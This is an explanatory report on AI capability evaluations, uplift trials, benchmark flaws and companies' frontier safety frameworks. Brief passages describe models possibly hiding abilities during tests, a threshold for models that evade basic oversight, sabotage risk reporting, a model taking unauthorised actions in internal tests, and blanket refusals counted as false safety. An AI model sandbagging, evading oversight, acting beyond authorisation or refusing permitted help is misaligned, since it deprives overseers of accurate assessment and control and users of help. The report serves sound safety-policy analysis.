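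Someone who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises will end up with instructions suited to those particular questions. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 200 questions, that could mean 4, 147 and 49.

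This protection costs precision. If the model answers 35 of the last 49 questions correctly, its score is 71%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a score *p* on *n* questions is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives a range from 59% to 84%. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times with similar questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 1,000 questions in the final set, the margin would shrink from 13 percentage points to 3. Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-question safety tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. There are also better formulas. In a report called NIST AI 800-3, NIST applies a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, and finds that it often measures the uncertainty more precisely.

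A model's score depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If the model diagnoses a particular fault correctly 10% of the time, its chance of at least one correct diagnosis in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The 65% figure is right for a user who can recognise a correct answer, such as a hacker who can check whether a program runs. A novice who can't tell which diagnosis is correct gets much less from the extra attempts.

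If another AI model marks the answers, the network advises comparing its marks with human judgments on a representative sample. Suppose experts judge 30 of 50 answers correct and 20 wrong, and the grading model passes 29 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the experts 88% of the time. But because it passes a quarter of the wrong answers, a weak model that gets 20% right would score about 39%, and a strong one that gets 80% right would score about 82%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 43. To correct for this, the evaluator must measure separately how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails correct ones.

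The network's advice does not cover how to interpret results, so it leaves the regulator's question unanswered. The evaluator knows that the model scored 71%, give or take 13 points, but the advice doesn't say whether this calls for a filter. The third part of the US draft, on analysis and reporting, recommends stating the uncertainty and keeping claims within what the benchmark measures, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. This should stop the evaluator from announcing that the model "can help build a bioweapon", but someone still has to decide which score is too high.

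The network also leaves out agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials, and refers evaluators elsewhere for some of them. Smith reports that the US draft describes automated benchmarks as less effective when people are part of the task, which is the case with misuse by a novice.

### Why failures prove less than successes

A single working program shows that a model can write one, as long as evaluators check that it didn't copy the answer. A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have been unlucky, misunderstood the instructions, refused, or needed a tool it didn't have.

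Evaluators can at least put a number on bad luck. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

So after zero successes in ten runs, a true success rate of up to about 26% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided convention gives 31%.)

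| Runs, all of them failures | True success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.3% |

Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 3%, a group that runs the model 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent and failed ones don't expose the group.

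Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. It recommends running every task several times, and the researchers used five runs themselves. They also found that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. An unreliable model is a bad buy for a company that wants to automate its accounts, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can check the output and retry.

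More runs don't correct for poor elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In the original tests for a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Google researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Running the original tests a million times would have produced a very narrow confidence interval around 5%, but that interval would have applied only to the model with those tools and instructions, and an attacker can choose others.

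### A trial with 153 novices

A model that does well on a test may not be useful to the people policymakers worry about. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence on this in biology.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

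The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of the two groups:

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval from about −9 to +6 points. This approximation is unreliable with so few successes. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about −10 to +7.

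An increase of 7 points would have roughly doubled the success rate. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no meaningful help, and it doesn't show that they helped, either. People with AI models succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A government that had decided to require filters once a model tripled novices' success rate could conclude from this trial that the models stayed below that threshold, but it couldn't conclude this if it had set the threshold at a doubling.

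The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the predicted gains of 22 and 15 percentage points both lie well outside the interval, so the result is evidence against a large effect in this setting.

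There are signs of a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a roughly 86% probability of any positive effect. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. In cell growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

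Models that outperform experts on biology benchmarks may have helped so little partly because they made errors that an expert might notice but a novice often can't. In the participants' chat records, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching someone do them. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more weren't more successful at growing cells.

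The researchers don't present the trial as a worst case. A real attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks or build special software around the model. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain suspicious materials or connect the separate tasks into one project.

The models in the trial are also out of date. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and other models from that period, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance for its current models. This is the company's own judgment and concerns skilled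 users rather than novices, but it is a good reason not to cite the trial as evidence about the models on sale in late 2026.

### Tests that are too easy or wrong

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. This can happen to agent tests such as METR's, which estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take, and the estimate depends on having tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It reported a result of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The true figure could be 17 hours or 70, and the difference matters considerably to anyone deciding how closely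 to supervise the model.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. To measure how long a two-week task takes a person, METR has to pay skilled people, preferably several, to spend two weeks on it.

Benchmarks can also contain errors. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, to compare their models' coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed".

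At least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If the checks rejected every correct solution to those problems, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. A model that remembered the expected solutions from its training could score higher. OpenAI examined only problems that models tended to fail, so the 362 it did not examine may contain faults too.

Faulty checks make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a regulator to miss a danger, while memorised answers make it look more capable. When a benchmark has both problems, a regulator can't tell from the score alone which has the larger effect.

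Errors in answer keys can distort other measurements even more than they distort accuracy. The Princeton researchers tested whether agents can tell when they are about to fail. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that confidently solved one of those tasks was counted as overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's score for self-knowledge improved.

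Keeping test questions secret helps prevent models from scoring well by memorising the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors. OpenAI could find errors in SWE-bench Verified because its questions were public.

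### Tests with a single question

Evaluators who test safeguards rather than capabilities often send a model one harmful request at a time and count the refusals. Anthropic criticised this practice on 13 November 2026 in a paper on building safety evaluations. People usually get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model that "handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

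The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and over several messages the conversation turns into preparation for a romance scam. Each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

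Failing a whole conversation for one bad answer is sensible, but it makes scores depend on the length of the conversation. A model with a 2% chance of a bad answer to each message would fail about 10% of five-message conversations and 33% of twenty-message ones. Two developers who both report "multi-turn" results could therefore get very different figures for equally safe models.

Anthropic also objects to refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score while failing to help people in a crisis. The test lacks construct validity because it counts refusals, while the developer wants to know whether the answers reduce harm. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. It also warns that AI graders sometimes pass an answer because it contains a safety warning, even though the answer includes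 harmful information. Wrongly passing an answer is the kind of error that matters most in the laboratory example above.

Single-question tests can miss differences in how models behave in longer conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of how models treat young users, includes both single requests and longer conversations. It reports a correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on the two, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is fairly high, but some models' ranks changed considerably. GLM-4-32B was sixth on single requests and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

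Some evidence suggests that a single-turn test may be adequate for estimating how often a model refuses openly harmful tasks. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates for eight models that use software tools. The two rates differed by 6 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often in the multi-turn test and four in the single-turn test. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the tests also differed in wording and available tools. It also concerns agents carrying out harmful tasks over many steps rather than users who slowly disguise a request, so a single-turn test may still be a poor guide to how a model handles such users.

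### Whether evaluations can carry regulation

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that governments should not base policy mainly on evaluations. They accept that tests establish a lower bound on a model's ability, since it can do at least what it did in the test. But a regulator who wants to declare a model safe needs an upper bound, and no accepted method can show that evaluators have found everything a model can do. A developer might also improve the model's tools after the test, as the Naptime researchers did.

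They make three further arguments. Tests of today's models can't reliably predict what future models will be able to do, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the weaker "precursor" abilities that developers watch for, or without them. Evaluators can only test for threats they have thought of. And a model with harmful goals of its own might hide abilities during the test, or use ones that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

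A reasonable reply for misuse is that a regulator only needs to know what attackers can get out of a model, not everything it could ever do, so it's enough for evaluators to be better at elicitation than the attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart concede part of this. Evaluators can use versions of a model without safeguards, or train it further on the dangerous task. The novice trial makes the reply more plausible for amateurs, since many participants struggled to get useful answers from models that do very well in experts' hands. The reply offers little reassurance about a hostile state, which may have skilled specialists and a stolen copy of the model. The mustard gas case also shows that developers can overlook a weakness that takes little skill to find.

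Another reply is that regulation can require safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, instead of treating a failed attempt as proof of safety. Several developers applied safeguards on this basis for biology in 2025. As of September 2026, Anthropic takes a similar position. It no longer has the evidence to reassure people about its current models, so it restricts more biological research. This approach puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as Barnett and Thiergart would want.

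The rule becomes less informative as models improve. If tests can't rule out danger for any leading model, they no longer help a regulator distinguish between those models, and safety depends on whether the safeguards work. Tests would still be useful for smaller models, and for showing which dangers are real enough to justify a safeguard.

The evidence on forecasting is mixed. Experts were badly wrong about the novice trial, and METR's tasks stopped giving reliable readings just when they were needed for the most capable models. But biology offers an example of a precursor that gave developers some warning. Models outperformed experts on written tests before anyone could detect a clear benefit to novices in the laboratory. Nobody knows how long that gap lasts, and one example doesn't show that other dangers will follow the same order. Barnett and Thiergart's argument about models with goals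 of their own is harder to answer with this evidence, because all of it comes from tests in which people were trying to get a model to do something.

Their argument is convincing against a rule that treats passing a test as proof that a model is safe. It's much weaker against using tests to trigger action, and they acknowledge that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which someone must act. They don't claim to have an adequate replacement. Their recommendations include outside auditors with the same access as the developer, stronger security, continuous monitoring for signs of misalignment, and "conservative red lines", under which a developer stops well before the measured ability reaches the dangerous level.

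The novice trial shows how much such caution could matter. If the red line were a doubling of novices' success, a rule based only on the measured result would not have required safeguards for the mid-2025 models, since novices who had them finished slightly less often than those who didn't. A rule that requires safeguards unless the whole confidence interval is below a doubling would have required them, because the interval extends to 2.62.

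## From a test result to a decision

One of the two rules for the novice trial puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the model is dangerous, and the other puts it on the company that wants to release it. Developers choose between rules like these in their frontier safety frameworks, which also describe what the company must do next and sometimes who makes the decision.

A framework consists largely of if-then commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a complete framework as having a measurable sign of danger, a measurable standard for the safeguards, and a risk model to explain why safeguards that meet the standard keep the remaining risk below a limit. Under such a framework, a company that can't meet the standard pauses.

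The more harm a model could add, the stricter the standard for its safeguards must be. With a limit of $100 million a year, the model in the electricity example would need safeguards that stop 75% of the attacks that rely on it, and a later model that added $1 billion would need safeguards that stop 90%. A company can set these standards in advance only if it states how much risk it will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and all earned less than 25% of the marks for defining a tolerance.

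### From early warning to sign-off

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the sequence in detail. Suppose the company has trained a new version of a model and worries that novices could use it to make biological weapons.

Staff first use general benchmarks to check whether the version is meaningfully stronger than the last one they assessed in full. If it is, and if the improvement could undermine the case for calling the model's risks acceptable, they run early-warning evaluations, which test the scenarios in the threat model. They try to give the model the extra tools and computing power that a real attacker might add. A completely new model normally goes through this process before its first outside release.

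They then compare the results with an alert threshold. This is slightly below the level at which the model would need safeguards, so that a model doesn't pass that level unnoticed before the next assessment. In simplified form:

alert level = critical level − monthly progress × months until the next assessment

In a hypothetical example, the critical level is a score of 60% on a set of laboratory problems, scores rise by 3 points a month, and the company tests every six months. The alert level should then be 42%. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the alert level should be 24%.

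Nobody knows the real rate of progress this precisely. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin of scale between the tested model and the dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations couldn't support a precise margin, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also admits in its log of policy updates that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the margin.

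When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind's staff assess more fully how close it is to a "Critical Capability Level", with outside experts if needed. In biology, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Staff draw on test scores, expert opinion and reports from models already in use. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test was too easy, but it also means the company can change the threshold after a model has reached it.

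If the model has reached the critical level, the company needs two kinds of protection. Deployment mitigations, such as filters and identity checks, make misuse harder. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because anyone who steals them can remove the filters. Google DeepMind recommends a security standard for each level but may accept a different one, for example if its rivals don't protect similar models any better.

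Staff then assess the residual risk by considering how well the safeguards held up in testing, how widely the company will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case. Finally, what the framework calls "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, this review is required only before an outside release. The company can keep developing the model and using it internally without a review, although security requirements still apply. A model that could speed up AI research also needs a review before high-risk internal uses.

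One factor in the residual-risk review is what other companies have already released. Google DeepMind reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and less well protected, its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning can be correct for each company but hide the risk their models create together. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1%, rises to 3% once one poorly protected model is available, and stays there as more are released. If five companies offer such models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make no difference, even though the five together have tripled the risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

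### When tests can't rule a danger out

An assessment can show that a model is clearly below a threshold, show that it has crossed the threshold, or be inconclusive. Companies increasingly get inconclusive results, and how they respond depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Let *H* be the yearly harm that a precaution would prevent if the dangerous ability is real, and *c* the yearly cost of the precaution. On average, the precaution is worth taking if the probability that the ability is real exceeds *c*/*H*. Suppose filters would prevent $400 million of harm and cost $20 million, mostly by inconveniencing legitimate biologists. They are worth having if there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose that withholding the model would prevent the same harm but cost $300 million in lost benefits. That would require a probability above 75%. The same inconclusive test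 can therefore justify filters without justifying a halt. (Someone who is especially averse to catastrophes would act at lower probabilities than these.)

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted.

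In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could seriously help novices with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways past the classifiers, and tighter security.

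Shortly before the activation, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the package's security requirements. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This reasoning fits the threat model, but the timing illustrates a weakness of if-then commitments. A company that sets both the condition and the required response can change the response just before it has to act on it.

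OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a browser and other software. The company defined "High" capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway and switched on the matching safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company took the same approach when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Some weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

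Google DeepMind includes this uncertainty in one of its thresholds. A model reaches the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The model then gets regular reviews of the risk that it might act against its operators, including when staff use it internally.

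When a company says it can't rule out a danger, the danger could be anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. Readers don't know whether the company's experts put the probability at 5% or 60%, and those two estimates could require very different precautions.

Anthropic has also acted without making either finding. Its policy once required a written argument about the dangers of models with harmful goals as soon as a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

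In September 2026 Anthropic judged that it had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to design and use a new weapon, capable of damage comparable to Covid-19 or worse, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

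At CB-1, Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least that strong to more uses and share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It also recommends that developers whose models reach CB-2 have protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard itself regardless of what its competitors do.

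A model could help an expert team considerably and still be below CB-2 if the team would still need the specialist. In 2025, the corresponding threshold covered substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic revised the definition again in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the danger more closely. Anyone comparing Anthropic's findings over time therefore has to check whether a difference comes from the model or from a change in the threshold.

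### Who decides, and who can overrule

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's framework is version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

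| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who oversees the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Unnamed governance bodies |
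| Effect of competitors' conduct | Determines when the company promises to delay | May loosen requirements, under conditions | May make a remaining risk acceptable |

At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's publicly released models. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards.

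They have to approve the report themselves if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. A second approval makes sense here because any company under commercial pressure would find that argument convenient. The Trust can also demand an outside review, and must approve the choice of reviewers. Employees can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

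OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership, as OpenAI explained when it published its Preparedness Framework. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the group's power in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The chief executive appoints the group's members, can reject its advice, and can decide without it. The framework says explicitly that the group can't "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, but the published procedure doesn't require its approval before a release.

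OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The advisory group and the board's committee may examine the results, although OpenAI doesn't promise in the post that they will do so each time.

Google DeepMind's framework is the least clear about who decides. Its governance section is a single paragraph mentioning legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls this section thin and notes the reliance on internal judgement. The company may well have a rigorous process, but an outsider couldn't use the framework to find out who had approved a release that went badly.

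### How a safety case differs from a test

A threshold test asks whether a model has a certain ability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, so it also has to deal with the safeguards and the people using the model. Here is an invented example:

- **Claim:** Offering this model on the company's website won't make a novice significantly more likely to produce a known pathogen.
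- **Argument:** A novice would need a complete procedure and help when experiments fail, and the filters block both.
- **Evidence:** Biologists spent 400 hours trying to get past the filters and never obtained a complete procedure.

A critic can accept the evidence and still reject the argument, because 400 hours of testing are too few to rule out success after release. With no successes in that time, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 3/400, or one success every 133 hours. If attackers spend 10,000 hours on the website after release, they could get up to about 75 complete procedures, even if they are no more skilled than the biologists. The company would need more testing, or evidence that it would notice and block these users before they succeeded.

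The claim also covers only the website. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, so the company needs a separate argument that its security is good enough. A safety case makes gaps like these easier to find because the company has to spell out how its evidence supports its conclusion.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three types of argument in these cases. A company can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A low score on a capability test supports only the first argument. Once a company can't rule out the ability, it has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, which explains much of the recent interest in safety cases.

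Anthropic used to define each safety level by a list of required controls. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue. For example, a developer at CB-1 should make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model will make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. An outsider can check whether a company has installed a required filter, but needs expertise and inside information to judge whether its whole case is convincing.

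OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes safety cases for training runs as well as releases, and calls them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

### How little the frameworks promise

The study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI is the most detailed comparison of companies' commitments. They turned risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They then scored twelve companies' frameworks on each criterion, giving a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement with every score.

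Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on every criterion would reach 51%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use, but even 51% falls well short of the standard.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
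| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries. Only Anthropic had something like a dedicated executive for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company had much in risk analysis for the others to copy, which is consistent with how hard it is to estimate how many attacks will be attempted, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do when none have happened yet.

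Stelling and colleagues found that companies often keep their most important promises vague. A company might say that it "may consider" pausing, or that it will develop safeguards when it needs them. They also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions of a framework, without a clear explanation. They conclude that the frameworks help companies improve their own practices more than they help outsiders hold companies to account.

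The scores measure what a company promises in its document, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. Scoring also involves judgement, and the standard comes from earlier work that shares an author with the study. The results cover frameworks published by 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest update.

Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's April 2025 framework would allow the company to do. They used a method from design research that sorts the features of an object by how strongly they push people towards an action. A speed bump, for example, pushes drivers to slow down more strongly than a road sign does. Applied to a policy, the method separates what the policy demands from what it requests, encourages or allows.

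One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it requests systematic testing for only a few kinds of risk and does not require it for any. The analysis also argues that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI removed that category and attached no safeguards to it. Finally, it found that the framework allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

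These findings differ in strength. The text directly supports the one about the chief executive's authority. The finding that the framework requires nothing is less informative, since it would apply to almost any voluntary policy that a company can ignore or rewrite. Leaving Medium models without extra safeguards isn't quite the same as encouraging their release, because any threshold exempts the models below it.

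OpenAI may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

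### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy contained the industry's clearest if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone.

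Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) adds that capability thresholds had turned out to be blurrier than it expected, that government action was slow, and that a single company would struggle to meet the requirements for the highest levels.

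The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if progress is normally ninefold a year, it would become 81-fold (9 × 9).

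Anthropic would have to delay in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic then needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays until it has one or no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic then delays until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

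Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. A model that reached CB-2 but couldn't automate AI research wouldn't trigger them either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and nothing in the policy prevents that. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, the company will usually be free to continue when it is uncertain.

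Anthropic's argument has some merit. A pause by one company prevents little harm if customers switch to a similar model with weaker filters, and the old pledge was never fully binding, because the company could always amend its policy. Admitting this is arguably better than keeping a promise that nobody expects the company to honour. The company also explained its reasons and published a changelog, which many companies don't do when they weaken a commitment.

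But the argument is much stronger as an explanation of why a company would want to drop the pledge than as evidence that the public would be safer without it. A promise to pause is most valuable when competition means that pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. If every developer waits for proof that the others are being careful, none of them has to be careful first. Conditional promises could solve this problem if companies could verify each other's safeguards, but at present they mostly can't.

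In exchange, Anthropic added Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", and the company will publicly grade its own progress on them. These additions give outsiders more information about what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

### The release that OpenAI held back

A few months later, tests did stop a release at OpenAI, whose framework promised relatively little. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things nobody had authorised it to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

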